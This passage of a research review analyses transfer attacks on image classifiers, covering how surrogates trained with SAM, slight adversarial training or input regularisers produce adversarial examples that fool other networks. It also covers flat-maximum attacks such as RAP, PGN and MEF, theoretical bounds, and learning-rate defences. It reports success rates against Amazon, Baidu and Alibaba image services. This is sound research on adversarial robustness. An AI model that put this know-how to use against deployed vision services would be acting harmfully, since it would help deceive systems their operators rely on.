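All of these surrogates are ready before the attack starts. An attacker can also adjust the weights while computing each adversarial example, which requires no training data. Chen, Feng and colleagues, in *Enhancing Adversarial Transferability with Adversarial Weight Tuning*, a paper presented at the AAAI conference in 2025, do this with a step modelled on SAM. They start from a combined loss, the loss on the current adversarial example xₜ plus the loss on the original image x:

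C(w) = L(w; xₜ, y) + L(w; x, y).

Before each image update, the method moves the weights slightly uphill on C, computes the gradient there, and uses it to take a small downhill step from the starting weights. It then updates the image with an attack that already searches for flat adversarial examples. After finishing the image, it restores the original weights.

With a ResNet surrogate and a budget of 16/255, weight tuning reached a success rate of 59.0% against ViT-B, compared with 49.2% for the best of eight rival attacks. The gains against convolutional targets were smaller, for example from 75.3% to 79.1% against Inception v3. Chen and colleagues also added weight tuning alone to four attacks that transform the image, which raised their success rates by between 5 and 16 points, averaged over nine targets.

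It isn't clear that flatness produces these gains. The downhill step also trains the surrogate to classify the current adversarial example correctly, so each attack includes a small amount of adversarial training. The image then has to fool a network that is being trained to resist it, which may push the attack towards weaknesses that other networks share. Running the attack without the uphill step would show how much the SAM-like part contributes.

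Chen and colleagues justify the method partly by a link between weight space and input space. Across images, the length of the loss gradient with respect to the weights correlated at 0.93 with the length of the gradient with respect to the image. But the network's confidence could produce this correlation on its own. With cross-entropy loss and two classes, both gradients contain the factor 1 − p, where p is the probability the network gives the correct label. This factor is 0.01 for an image with p = 0.99 and 0.2 for one with p = 0.8, so both gradients will tend to be far shorter for the first image. Gradient length also measures slope, not curvature. For both reasons, the correlation is weak evidence that a network whose loss is flat in weight space also has a smooth loss in input space.

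In *Learning with Bilevel-Minimax Optimization for Efficient and Reliable Transfer Attacks* (August 2026), Liu, Guo and Gao also let the surrogate's weights change during the attack. The weights move downhill on the loss of the adversarial example plus a multiple of the loss of the original image. Unlike SAM, their method has no uphill move, but they report that about ten steps make the surrogate's loss landscape smoother. They combine the weight changes with a learned starting point for the perturbation.

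Two of their comparisons help isolate the effect of the weight changes. On ImageNet, the fast version of the attack uses changing weights only to learn the starting point, then attacks the fixed network. Its average success rate was 46.5%, compared with 39.5% for a standard attack with momentum and random resizing. Changing the weights throughout raised the average to 49.3%, with gains of 2.5 points against transformers and 1.9 against ordinary convolutional networks.

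The other comparison uses networks that label every pixel of a street scene. A stronger attack leaves less overlap between the predicted and true regions. With one convolutional surrogate, a momentum attack cut the overlap for the transformer SegFormer from 76.5% to 33.0%. A learned starting point lowered it to 29.8%, and changing the surrogate's weights lowered it further to 28.5%. Against the convolutional network UPerNet, however, the weight changes weakened the attack slightly, raising the overlap from 1.6% to 2.0%. In these experiments, adapting the weights helps a little against architectures unlike the surrogate's, but most of the improvement comes from the starting point.

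### Does flatness explain SAM's success?

Gubri and colleagues report Hessian sharpness for the ordinary CIFAR-10 surrogate but not for the ones trained with SAM. Their experiments therefore show that SAM improves transfer, but the claim that it does so by finding flatter minima relies on other researchers' findings about SAM. Because they had already trained SAM surrogates with a range of ρ values to tune ρ, measuring the sharpness of each would take little extra work and would show whether the flattest surrogates also transfer best.

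The results rule out some simpler explanations. A network trained with SAM at a large ρ doesn't classify ImageNet better than the ordinary network, and stronger weight decay, another common way to restrain the weights, doesn't produce the same benefit.

With large-neighbourhood SAM, transfer was highest at the end of training, under the same learning-rate schedule that made transfer from the ordinary surrogate decline. Low learning rates and long training therefore reduce transfer only in combination with something that SAM prevents. Gubri and colleagues argue that SAM keeps the weights out of deep, sharp holes. This result is better evidence than the timing of the sharpness curves that early stopping and SAM work for the same reason, because the researchers changed the training method and the decline disappeared. But the result would look the same if SAM prevented the network from learning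 brittle patterns late in training, so it doesn't settle whether flatness or robust features explain the improved transfer.

Zhang and colleagues independently confirmed SAM's benefit but explained it differently. For each method, they trained three networks with different random seeds on ImageNette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet. At the middle of three perturbation budgets, attacks succeeded 27% of the time with ordinary training and 52% with SAM, averaged over four targets. Another weight-space method, which penalises the length of the loss gradient with respect to the weights, reached only 31%, and its results varied widely between seeds. Discouraging steep slopes in weight space is evidently not enough to match SAM, although a differently tuned penalty might have done better.

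Zhang and colleagues also tried two input-space penalties, which reduce how strongly the loss or the network's outputs respond to changes in the image. These reached 68% and 70%, and adding SAM raised both to about 78%. According to Zhang and colleagues, flattening the loss in weight space smooths it in input space only slightly and unreliably. They credit SAM mainly with improving gradient similarity, which is how closely the surrogate's input gradients align with the target's. The input-space penalties gave smoother networks than SAM did, but not always better transfer, so smoothness alone can't explain transfer.

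## The view that input smoothness and gradient similarity decide transfer

A transfer attack uses only the surrogate's input gradients, so flat weights can help an attacker only by changing those gradients. Zhang and colleagues hold that how well an attack transfers depends largely on how similar the surrogate's gradients are to the target's and on input smoothness, which is how little the surrogate's gradient changes as the image changes.

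Both ideas go back to *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?* (2019), in which Demontis, Melis and colleagues found that adversarial examples transferred better when the surrogate's loss surface had fewer local peaks and when its gradients lined up with the target's. In *TRS* (2021), Yang, Li and colleagues expressed these findings as mathematical bounds on transfer. Zhang and colleagues adapted the lower bound in 2023 and measured how different ways of training a surrogate change each property.

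### Measuring the two properties

Write ℓ_F for the surrogate's loss and ℓ_G for the target's. Their gradient similarity at an image x is the cosine of the angle between the two gradients:

S(x) = (∇ₓℓ_F · ∇ₓℓ_G) ÷ (‖∇ₓℓ_F‖ × ‖∇ₓℓ_G‖).

The cosine similarity is 1 if the gradients point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposed. Zhang and colleagues measured an average of 0.141, an angle of about 82°, for an ordinarily trained ResNet-18 and VGG-16 on CIFAR-10. This is well above chance, although the gradients are nearly at right angles, because a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values and two random directions in that many dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.02 in size.

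Yang and colleagues define smoothness by a single number β, the largest value of

‖∇ₓℓ(x₁) − ∇ₓℓ(x₂)‖ ÷ ‖x₁ − x₂‖

over all pairs of inputs. A smaller β means a smoother network. One rough spot anywhere in input space sets β for the whole network, even if no real image lies near it. Zhang and colleagues therefore use the curvature at real images, σ, which is the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian with respect to the pixels. They average it over images in their experiments and take its maximum in their theorem. The calculation resembles the one for weight-space sharpness, but it differentiates with respect to the image and leaves the weights fixed.

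### A lower bound on transfer

Let δ be the perturbation, with Euclidean length at most R. The proof compares the component of δ along the surrogate's gradient with the component along the target's gradient that is needed to fool the target.

Fooling the surrogate means raising the loss for the correct label above the loss for some wrong label. The push supplies part of this rise, and curvature supplies at most ½σ_F R². On every image where the attack succeeds, the push must therefore have been at least

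c_F = the lowest value, over the images, of [lowest wrong-label loss at x + δ − correct-label loss at x − ½σ_F R²] ÷ ‖∇ₓℓ_F‖.

By the same reasoning, the target is certain to misclassify an image if the push along its own gradient reaches

c_G = the highest value, over the images, of [lowest wrong-label loss at x + δ − correct-label loss at x + ½σ_G R²] ÷ ‖∇ₓℓ_G‖,

where the losses are now the target's. Going from one gradient to the other can reduce the push by at most R√(2 − 2S), because √(2 − 2S) is the distance between two arrows of length one whose cosine is S. Markov's inequality, which limits how often a quantity can stray far from its average, then gives

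probability of transfer ≥ (1 − α) − (n_F + n_G) − [R(1 + α) − c_F(1 − α)] ÷ (R − c_G) − [R(1 − α) ÷ (R − c_G)] × √(2 − 2S_min),

provided that R is larger than c_G. The terms work as follows:

- 1 − α is the share of images on which the attack fools the surrogate.
- n_F and n_G are the two networks' error rates on ordinary images. They count against the attacker because the theorem covers only images that both networks classify correctly before the attack.
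- The third term depends on how smooth each network is. A smoother surrogate has a higher c_F and a smoother target a lower c_G, and both changes raise the bound.
- The last term is the cost of misaligned gradients. S_min is the lowest similarity on any image.

This version covers attacks that succeed with any wrong label. Yang and colleagues focus on the version for targeted attacks, where the attacker chooses the wrong label. That version has the same structure, with the signs of c_F and c_G reversed.

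Suppose the attack always fools the surrogate and neither network makes errors on ordinary images. The bound then simplifies to

(c_F − c_G − R√(2 − 2S_min)) ÷ (R − c_G).

With R = 1, c_F = 0.9, c_G = 0.1 and a worst-case similarity of 0.9, at least 39% of the adversarial examples must transfer. If the surrogate is rougher, so that c_F is 0.7, the guaranteed share drops to 17%. If instead the worst-case similarity drops to 0.68, no transfer is guaranteed.

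No realistic pair of networks has a guarantee when the worst-case similarity is below 0.5. A perturbation of length R can't move an image farther than R in any direction, so c_F is at most R, and c_G is positive if the target was nearly certain about even one image before the attack. The numerator can then be positive only if √(2 − 2S_min) is less than 1, which requires a similarity above 0.5 on every image. If the two gradients point in opposite directions on even one image, S_min is −1, however well they agree on the others.

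Real networks fall far below this threshold. The average similarity between ResNet-18 and VGG-16 was 0.141, and the best surrogate in that comparison reached only 0.219. The theorem therefore guarantees no transfer between them, yet attacks from the ordinary ResNet-18 fooled VGG-16 42.3% of the time at a budget of 4/255. A small cosine can be enough because ordinary networks are fragile. At that budget a perturbation can have a length of 0.87, so a cosine of 0.14 moves the input about 0.12 along the target's gradient.

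The theorem is still useful for deciding what to measure, but raising a lower bound doesn't necessarily raise the quantity it bounds, so the case for this view has to rest on experiments.

### Why smoothness can also prevent transfer

Yang and colleagues developed their theory for defence. They wanted to train ensembles (groups of networks that classify an image together) whose members don't all misclassify the same adversarial examples. They recommend making the members smooth, while Zhang and colleagues recommend smoothness to attackers.

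Both can be right, because smoothness keeps the angle between two models' gradients roughly the same from the original image to the edge of the attack's budget. The attack therefore transfers if the gradients start out pointing the same way and fails if they start at right angles. When gradients turn quickly, a right angle at the original image does little to prevent transfer. Yang and colleagues point out that two classifiers' decision boundaries can lie arbitrarily close together and still be orthogonal almost everywhere.

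They also prove an upper bound for small perturbations:

probability of transfer ≤ (ξ_F + ξ_G) ÷ [ℓ_min − RB(1 + √((1 + S_max)/2)) − βR²].

Here ξ_F and ξ_G are the networks' average losses on ordinary images, B is a limit on the length of their gradients, S_max is the highest similarity on any input, and ℓ_min is the lowest loss that either network gives to the attacker's chosen label before the attack. A smaller β lowers this upper bound and raises the lower one. Smoothness therefore narrows the range of possible transfer rates but does not determine whether the actual rate is high or low.

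Their experiments fit this account. On CIFAR-10, they attacked whole ensembles using the basic iterative method, with perturbations of up to 0.01 on a pixel scale from 0 to 1. An ensemble trained only to have dissimilar gradients classified 0.0% of the adversarial examples correctly. Adding a penalty on the length of the gradients at the training images raised this to 17.1%, and penalising the longest gradient in each image's neighbourhood raised it to 50.6%. But short gradients also make each member harder to fool on its own, so the improvement doesn't come only from reduced transfer.

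### Slight adversarial training

Adversarial training lowers the worst loss near each training image instead of the loss at the image itself:

minimise over the weights: the average of [maximum of ℓ(x + δ, y) over all δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ r].

The training budget r is separate from the budget an attacker later uses. Researchers normally choose a large r to make a network robust. *A Little Robustness Goes a Long Way* (Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon, 2021) found that networks trained with a very small r make unusually good surrogates.

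As r grows, transfer first improves and then gets worse. Zhang and colleagues tested this with training budgets from 0.01 to 1 on CIFAR-10 and from 0.05 to 5 on ImageNette. They also tried adversarial examples from the ImageNette surrogates on three commercial image-recognition services. The table gives success rates in per cent for untargeted attacks.

| Service and attack budget | Ordinary surrogate | Adversarial training, r = 1 | Adversarial training, r = 5 |
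|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon, 8/255 | 9.4 | 9.6 | 7.8 |
| Amazon, 16/255 | 13.4 | 24.0 | 16.0 |
| Baidu, 8/255 | 30.0 | 38.2 | 22.2 |
| Baidu, 16/255 | 53.8 | 60.4 | 53.4 |
| Alibaba, 8/255 | 18.6 | 35.0 | 15.6 |
| Alibaba, 16/255 | 52.2 | 82.6 | 60.0 |

The surrogate trained at r = 1 does best in every row. The one trained at r = 5 does worse than an ordinary surrogate against all three services at 8/255. Even r = 5 is a small perturbation on images of this size. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a perturbation of r = 5 spread evenly over a 224 × 224 colour image changes each value by about 3.3 on a 0 to 255 scale, and r = 1 changes each by less than one.

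Mao and colleagues reported in 2022 that adversarial training showed no strong correlation with transfer to commercial services. This could be because transfer rises and then falls as the training budget grows, so a study that pools small and large budgets may find little correlation overall.

Zhang and colleagues explain the pattern as a trade-off between input smoothness and gradient similarity. In their measurements, as the training budget grew, input curvature fell steeply at first and then levelled off, while gradient similarity to ordinary targets fell gradually throughout. A small budget therefore makes the surrogate much smoother with little loss of similarity, but once the surrogate is smooth, a larger budget mostly reduces similarity.

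To explain the gain in smoothness, they first split the worst loss within distance r into the ordinary loss and the extra loss. If the image is at a local minimum of the loss, the slope there is zero and the extra loss is about ½σr², so training penalises the curvature σ. But an image needn't be exactly at a minimum. With a slope of 1 and a curvature of 10, the slope contributes 0.01 at r = 0.01 and the curvature only 0.0005, whereas at r = 1 they contribute 1 and 5. Very slight adversarial training therefore probably acts first on the slope, much like a direct penalty on the input gradient.

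The loss of similarity is harder to explain. Zhang and colleagues suggest that adversarial training causes it by changing the data. Many perturbed images fall outside the set of natural-looking images, so the surrogate in effect learns from a different distribution than the target did. Their experiments with data augmentation, which also changes the training distribution, are consistent with this explanation.

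Robust features could explain the same rise and fall. Springer and colleagues attributed the benefit of slight adversarial training to robust features. Adversarial training with a large perturbation budget may make the surrogate ignore moderately brittle patterns that ordinary targets still use, so its gradients would align less well with theirs. Robust features may be part of the reason for the gradient changes that the trade-off describes.

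### Four ways to regularise a surrogate

Adversarial training changes both the images and the smoothness of the network. To leave the images alone, Zhang and colleagues added penalties to ordinary training:

- Input-gradient regularisation penalises ‖∇ₓℓ‖, the slope of the loss with respect to the pixels.
- Jacobian regularisation penalises how strongly the network's raw class scores respond to the pixels.
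- Explicit gradient regularisation penalises the squared length of the loss gradient with respect to the weights.
- SAM flattens the loss in weight space.

The first two gave by far the smoothest networks, especially on CIFAR-10, while SAM gave the highest gradient similarity. The next table shows how these differences affected attacks from a ResNet-18 on a VGG-16, both trained on CIFAR-10. Similarity is the average cosine between the ResNet-18's gradients and those of an ordinarily trained VGG-16, and success rates are in per cent.

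| Surrogate training | Gradient similarity | Success at 4/255 | Success at 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.141 | 42.3 | 71.4 |
| Input-gradient regularisation | 0.139 | 55.6 | 93.2 |
| Jacobian regularisation | 0.185 | 65.8 | 91.3 |
| Explicit gradient regularisation | 0.153 | 52.5 | 87.1 |
| SAM | 0.196 | 64.3 | 94.1 |
| SAM with input-gradient regularisation | 0.153 | 58.2 | 95.5 |
| SAM with Jacobian regularisation | 0.219 | 70.1 | 96.6 |

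Input-gradient regularisation is the most informative case because it left gradient similarity almost unchanged but raised the success rate by 13 points at the smaller perturbation budget and 22 at the larger. Gradient similarity at the original image therefore can't explain all of transfer, and smoothness is the natural candidate for the rest.

Smoothness can't fully explain transfer either. On CIFAR-10, SAM beat input-gradient regularisation in 11 of 12 combinations of target and budget for untargeted attacks, although SAM's network was less smooth. On ImageNette, input-gradient regularisation beat SAM in 11 of 12. Jacobian regularisation also lost to SAM in 11 of 12 cases on CIFAR-10 but won all 12 on ImageNette.

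The ImageNette results may explain why slight adversarial training works so much better than SAM against unfamiliar architectures. At 8/255, SAM trailed input-gradient regularisation by only 4 points against VGG-16 but 23 against MobileNetV2. Smoothness depends only on the surrogate, so it might help against any target, whereas greater gradient similarity to one family of networks need not extend to another. Nobody has shown this directly for the transformers on which Gubri and colleagues found the largest gap.

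Zhang and colleagues combined SAM with an input regulariser to get both benefits. On CIFAR-10 at 4/255, SAM with Jacobian regularisation averaged 81.0% over four targets, compared with 75.9% for SAM alone and 74.2% for Jacobian regularisation alone. On ImageNette at the same budget, the rates were 33.0% for the combination, 19.5% for SAM alone and 26.5% for Jacobian regularisation alone.

Adding input-gradient regularisation to SAM lowered the CIFAR-10 average at 4/255 from 75.9% to 61.7%, probably because it also reduced gradient similarity. But against the commercial services, this combination was the strongest surrogate tested at 16/255, with success rates of 28.4% against Amazon, 63.8% against Baidu and 93.4% against Alibaba.

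SAM can also help when the surrogate is a vision transformer. On ImageNet, with a perturbation budget of 16/255, adversarial examples made on an ordinary ViT-B/16 fooled four normally trained convolutional networks 39.3% of the time on average, compared with 65.9% for examples made on a version trained with SAM. But the ordinary transformer was trained on a larger dataset with heavy data augmentation, while the SAM version was trained from scratch without heavy augmentation. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the usual training recipe reduces gradient similarity, so SAM may not account for the whole improvement.

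### How much the two properties explain

Zhang and colleagues also calculated correlations across all their surrogates, separately for 24 combinations of dataset, target and attack budget. A linear regression on smoothness and similarity accounted for 69% to 92% of the variation in success rates. Adding the surrogate's natural accuracy and the attack's success on the surrogate itself raised this by at most 5 percentage points.

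Similarity was the stronger predictor in 22 of the 24 combinations, but smoothness became more important as the perturbation budget grew. Against VGG-16 on CIFAR-10, the correlation with similarity fell from 0.92 at 4/255 to 0.82 at 16/255, while the correlation with smoothness rose from 0.61 to 0.77. We would expect this, because a larger perturbation moves the image farther from the point where the attacker first computed the gradient. It also explains why input-gradient regularisation did much better at 8/255 than at 4/255.

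These correlations probably overstate how well the theory would rank good surrogates. The collection includes networks trained with strong data augmentation, many of which had very low gradient similarity and transferred badly. Such extreme cases can produce a high correlation even if smoothness and gradient similarity predict little among the surrogates an attacker would seriously consider.

High gradient similarity is also nearly the same thing as successful transfer, because near the original image, a step along the surrogate's gradient raises the target's loss in proportion to the cosine between the two gradients. A high cosine therefore does not explain why a good surrogate's gradients align with those of other networks. Zhang and colleagues offer an explanation for SAM, which they call speculative. Other researchers have shown that SAM approximates Bayesian learning, so attacking one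 SAM network may resemble attacking the average of many networks.

An attacker can measure smoothness on the surrogate alone, but measuring similarity also requires the target's gradients. Zhang and colleagues instead compared surrogates of one architecture with each other and argued that the results carry over, because angles obey the triangle inequality. The inequality gives only a weak bound when angles are this large. If a surrogate's gradient is 80° from a reference network's, which is 80° from the target's, the angle between surrogate and target can be anything from 0° to 160°. Their direct measurements against VGG-16 are much better evidence that SAM's advantage carries over to another architecture.

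### Does flatness in the weights smooth the inputs?

If weight-space flatness reliably produced input smoothness, this view and the sharpness view would largely merge. There is a mathematical reason to expect some connection. Suppose a network's first layer multiplies the image x by a weight matrix W, and let g be the gradient of the loss with respect to that layer's output. The gradient with respect to W has length ‖g‖ × ‖x‖, while the gradient with respect to the image is Wᵀg, which is at most ‖W‖ × ‖g‖ long. Therefore

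‖∇ₓℓ‖ ≤ (‖W‖ ÷ ‖x‖) × ‖∇_W ℓ‖.

Training that shrinks the weight gradient therefore tightens a limit on the input gradient. But the factor ‖W‖ ÷ ‖x‖ can be large. It is 100 in the earlier one-weight model with w = 10 and x = 0.1. The inequality also limits only the slope, which doesn't directly limit the curvature. In *Why Neural Networks Find Simple Solutions* (2022), Dherin, Munn and colleagues proved more generally that pressure towards small gradients in weight space carries over to gradients in input space.

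Zhang and colleagues called this effect "marginal and unstable". They trained networks with SAM and with explicit gradient regularisation, at five strengths each, keeping natural accuracy above 90%, and measured the input curvature. Both methods usually made the networks smoother than ordinary training did, but the improvement was smaller and less consistent than with input regularisers.

Zimmer and Karame (2025), in *Tuning for Two Adversaries*, instead assume that the largest Hessian eigenvalue in weight space scales with the one in input space. To support this, they trained networks at different learning rates and computed the largest input-space eigenvalue on 100 CIFAR-10 images. Lower rates gave larger eigenvalues, so the networks were less smooth. Earlier work, including that of Cohen and colleagues, suggests that lower rates also lead to sharper weights.

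In both studies, flatter weights tend to go with greater input smoothness. The studies differ mainly on how strong and dependable the link is. Zimmer and Karame's measurement can't establish proportionality, because the learning rate may affect smoothness other than through sharpness. The learning rate also changes a network's accuracy and confidence, which can both affect the input Hessian. SAM targets weight-space sharpness more directly, so Zhang and colleagues' test is more relevant to surrogates trained for flatness.

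That test also has a gap, because on CIFAR-10 Zhang and colleagues tried neighbourhood sizes only up to 0.2, while the best surrogates of Gubri and colleagues used 0.3 or 0.4. Stronger flattening might increase input smoothness more. A better test would compute both Hessians on the same surrogates, over a wide range of neighbourhood sizes.

The same measurements could help explain early stopping. Benz and colleagues found that input gradients became less stable over ordinary training, which could explain why late surrogates transfer worse. Zimmer and Karame's results also fit a slow decline in transfer after the learning rate drops, if a low rate gradually makes the network less smooth. But they varied the starting rate of whole training runs and did not track one network through a learning-rate cut. Input smoothness therefore does not yet explain the sudden rise in transfer just after a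 cut.

### The target's own training

Most studies in this literature change the surrogate and leave the target alone, but Zimmer and Karame had the defender change the target's learning rate. Their attacker combined a fixed set of ten surrogates, with various architectures and default training settings, in an attack that searches for flat adversarial examples. The perturbation budget was 8/255, and each test used 1,000 images.

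They also tested Square Attack, a query-based attack that makes random changes to square patches of the image and uses the target's output scores to decide which changes to keep. It could query the target up to 500 times per image.

The table shows selected CIFAR-10 results as robust accuracy, the percentage of adversarial examples that the target still classifies correctly. This equals 100% minus the attack's success rate. The ensembles contain three networks, each trained on a separate third of the data.

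| Target and starting learning rate | Natural accuracy | Robust accuracy, transfer attack | Robust accuracy, query attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| One network, 0.1 | 95 | 0 | 26 |
| One network, 0.001 | 89 | 31 | 20 |
| One network, 0.0001 | 83 | 48 | 13 |
| Ensemble, 0.2 | 92 | 2 | 46 |
| Ensemble, 0.1 | 92 | 7 | 48 |
| Ensemble, 0.001 | 83 | 66 | 32 |
| Ensemble, 0.0001 | 75 | 62 | 20 |

Zimmer and Karame report a gain in robustness of up to 64%. This appears to mean percentage points, since the ensemble's robust accuracy rises from 2% at a learning rate of 0.2 to 66% at 0.001. The transfer attack's success rate falls from 98% to 34%. Compared with the default learning rate of 0.1, the gain is 59 points, and natural accuracy falls by 9 points. The largest gain for a single network is 49 points.

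The query-based attack shows the opposite trend. The ensemble's robust accuracy against it is 28 points higher at a learning rate of 0.1 than at 0.0001. A query attack searches the target's own loss surface, and rougher surfaces tend to have adversarial examples closer to the original image. For an image whose loss must rise by c, with slope s and curvature σ, Zimmer and Karame use an earlier result that the required perturbation is at least

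c/s − 2σc²/s³.

With c = 1 and s = 2, this minimum distance is 0.375 when σ = 0.5 and 0.25 when σ = 1. An attacker who can find a rough target's particular weak spots can therefore fool it more easily than a smooth one, even if examples made on other networks miss those spots.

On ImageNet the benefit was much smaller. Lowering the rate from 0.1 to 0.002 raised robust accuracy against transfer attacks from 11% to 21%. But natural accuracy fell from 69% to 56%, and robust accuracy against the query attack fell from 34% to 23%.

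Zimmer and Karame attribute the protection against transfer to lower smoothness and lower gradient similarity. Their measurements support the claim about similarity. With a fixed surrogate trained at a learning rate of 0.1, the median cosine similarity fell from about 0.25 for targets trained at high learning rates to nearly 0 for those trained at the lowest. This drop may partly reflect a difference in how the surrogates and targets were trained, since the surrogates all used the default learning rate. An attacker who also trained surrogates at a low learning rate might recover some of the lost transfer.

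Their theoretical argument about smoothness is weaker. They use a version of Yang and colleagues' upper bound with a separate term for the target:

ξ_G ÷ [ℓ_min − RB_G(1 + √((1 + S_max)/2)) − σ_G R²].

A less smooth target has a larger σ_G, which makes the denominator smaller and raises this limit, although they claim that the limit falls. If the first two parts of the denominator come to 3 and ξ_G is 0.1, raising σ_G R² from 1 to 2 doubles the term from 0.05 to 0.10. Lower similarity does reduce the limit, so the formula supports their conclusion only if the fall in similarity lowers the limit by more than the loss of smoothness raises it.

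Adversarially trained targets are also evidence against the idea that roughness protects against transfer. Adversarial training makes networks smoother, yet in Zimmer and Karame's comparison it protected a single network better than their best learning settings did. Those settings gave robust accuracies of 51% against transfer attacks and 30% against query attacks. Adversarial training gave accuracies 18 and 38 points higher, with almost the same natural accuracy. A smooth target can resist transferred examples if its loss also rises slowly, because changing its answer then takes a larger perturbation.

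The best surrogate may also depend on how the target was trained. Zhang and colleagues attacked a VGG-16 that had undergone slight adversarial training (r = 0.05). Adversarial examples from an ordinary ResNet-18 fooled it 22.5% of the time, compared with 47.1% for a surrogate trained with SAM and Jacobian regularisation and 69.6% for one adversarially trained in the same way as the target. Matching the target's training can therefore matter more than how well the surrogate works against ordinary networks.

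## Whether flat adversarial examples transfer better

An attacker who can't retrain the surrogate can still search for a flat adversarial example, one in a flat region of the surrogate's loss in input space. Ge, Liu and colleagues (2023) justify this search in *Boosting Adversarial Transferability by Achieving Flat Local Maxima* by likening computing a perturbation on a surrogate to training a network, and trying it on a target to testing that network on new data. Networks at flat minima in weight space often perform well on new data, so by this analogy flat maxima in input space should transfer well.

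"Boosting Adversarial Transferability by Achieving Flat Local Maxima" assumes that adversarial examples in flat regions of the loss transfer better. To test this, it adds a penalty on large gradients to the basic iterative method and to its momentum version. Both attacks transferred better with the penalty.

### What each attack measures

Qin and colleagues had already used the idea in 2022, in an attack called reverse adversarial perturbation (RAP). Write L(z) for the surrogate's loss on a perturbed image z. RAP solves

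maximise over z: the minimum of L(z + n) over all shifts n of at most ξ per pixel,

where z has to stay within the budget ε of the original image. At each step, the attack moves downhill from z to a nearby image with a much lower loss, computes the gradient there, and uses it to move z uphill. The inner shift works against the attacker, which explains the word "reverse". SAM has the same structure, with weights in place of pixels and the signs swapped.

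Suppose the loss has two peaks, one of height 4 and curvature 150, the other of height 3.5 and curvature 10. An ordinary attack selects the higher peak. If RAP searches within a distance ξ = 0.1, the lowest loss it finds is 3.25 near the sharp peak and 3.45 near the wide one, so it selects the wide one. With ξ = 0.05, the lowest losses are 3.81 and 3.49, so it selects the sharp one. The choice of ξ therefore determines how flat a peak must be for RAP to select it over a higher one.

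Ge and colleagues' attack, penalising gradient norm (PGN), uses the slope instead:

maximise over z: L(z) − λ × (the longest gradient within ξ of z).

At a distance of 0.1, the slopes of the two peaks are 15 and 1, so PGN's objective is higher at the wider peak when λ exceeds about 0.036. Computing the gradient of this penalty would normally require second derivatives. PGN avoids them by taking the difference between the loss gradients at two nearby points and dividing it by the distance between the points.

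Qiu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Boosting Adversarial Transferability with Low-Cost Optimization via Maximin Expected Flatness*, return to the loss but average it over a small patch. Their attack, maximin expected flatness (MEF), solves

maximise over z: the minimum, over patch centres c within γ of z, of the average loss within ξ of c.

Averaging makes the measure less sensitive to a single bad pixel combination, while the minimum still makes the attack look for weak spots.

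Qiu and colleagues sort other attacks by whether they measure the loss or its gradient, and whether they take the worst value nearby or the average. Two attacks from 2023, FEM and APP, use the average loss. TPA, an attack from *Transferability Bound Theory* (Fan, Li and colleagues, NeurIPS 2024), uses the average gradient length.

| Attack | What it measures | How it combines nearby values |
|---|---|---|
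| RAP | Loss | Worst point |
| PGN | Gradient length | Worst point |
| FEM, APP | Loss | Average |
| TPA | Gradient length | Average |
| MEF | Loss | Average over the worst patch |

The classification groups together different definitions of flatness. Qiu and colleagues formally define first-order flatness by how much the gradient changes nearby, whereas PGN and TPA penalise the gradient's norm. A loss with a constant slope of 5 is perfectly flat by the formal definition, but PGN would penalise it heavily.

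To compare worst-case and average-case attacks, Qiu and colleagues ran four attacks for 100 steps on 100 ImageNet images, with a ResNet-50 surrogate and an Inception v3 target. Once the success rate had levelled off, they measured the cosine between the gradients of successive steps. It was 0.10 for RAP and 0.25 for PGN, the worst-case attacks, and 0.38 for FEM and 0.88 for TPA, the average-case attacks. They conclude that worst-case attacks keep jumping between sensitive points, while average-case attacks settle too early on a mediocre plateau. The low cosines clearly show the jumping, but a high cosine could equally mean that the attack has found a good direction and kept to it.

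Another of their experiments complicates the case for flatness, because the attack that solved the flatness problem most exactly was evidently not the best. They tried using one to four gradient steps to find the worst patch. A more thorough search should lead to flatter adversarial examples, but it made the attack converge much more slowly and lowered its success rate. MEF therefore skips the separate search and reuses gradients from the previous update, which halves the computation. On the same 100 images, this version fooled Inception v3 90% to 98% of the time within 10 steps, while the version with a separate search reached 84% to 90% after 100.

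### Does flatness predict transfer?

Qiu and colleagues also measured flatness directly for nine attacks, including an early version of MEF. They made adversarial examples from 100 images on each of two surrogates, ResNet-50 and Inception v3, and sampled 100 points around each example. From these points they calculated the standard deviation of the loss and the "loss slope", the average change in loss divided by the distance moved. All the examples fooled the surrogate, so differences in white-box success can't explain the results.

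The table shows six of the nine attacks, with ResNet-50 as the surrogate. Success rates are percentages averaged over several targets. The table also gives the number of gradient computations per image that Qiu and colleagues allowed each attack.

| Attack | Cost | Loss slope | Standard deviation | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Momentum | 10 | 0.440 | 0.4084 | 58.3 |
| Nesterov momentum | 10 | 0.400 | 0.4077 | 62.8 |
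| Nesterov momentum with averaged nearby gradients | 200 | 0.318 | 0.3968 | 83.9 |
| RAP | 3,100 | 0.065 | 0.3939 | 79.6 |
| PGN | 400 | 0.100 | 0.3940 | 89.4 |
| MEF, early version | 200 | 0.063 | 0.3937 | 94.0 |

Flatter examples generally transferred better. Qiu and colleagues report rank correlations between success and standard deviation of −0.92 for ResNet-50 and −1 for Inception v3, where −1 means that the flatter attack always transfers better. Recalculating from their published values gives −0.88 and −0.95 instead, but confirms their correlations for the loss slope, −0.90 and −0.87. Their claim that the standard deviation predicts success better than the loss slope therefore holds for Inception v3 but not for ResNet-50.

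The correlations are strong, but each is based on nine attacks that differ in much more than flatness. There are also large exceptions. RAP's examples had a lower loss slope than PGN's on both surrogates, yet PGN's success rate was almost 10 points higher on both. On ResNet-50, the attack that averages nearby gradients had a success rate 4 points higher than RAP's, although its slope was five times as steep. The standard deviation varied by less than 4% across all nine attacks, while the success rate ranged from 58% to 94%. Such a small change seems unlikely to cause such a large effect.

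Most of the correlation comes from the difference between simple momentum attacks and attacks that sample the neighbourhood. Sampling could improve transfer for reasons other than flatness, for example by averaging out gradient directions specific to the surrogate. A better test would vary the strength of the flatness penalty in a single attack while keeping the samples and the number of gradient computations fixed.

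### The sceptical bound

Fan and colleagues set out to check the assumption mathematically. Let F be the surrogate and G the target, and let D(z) be the target's loss on an image z minus the surrogate's. The attacker wants the surrogate's loss on x + δ to be high and D to be close to zero, so that the target's loss is high too. For small perturbations, Fan and colleagues bound the average squared gap by the sum of three parts:

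- **Model difference:** the average of D(x)² + C‖δ‖²‖∇D(x)‖², which depends on how differently the two networks treat the original image.
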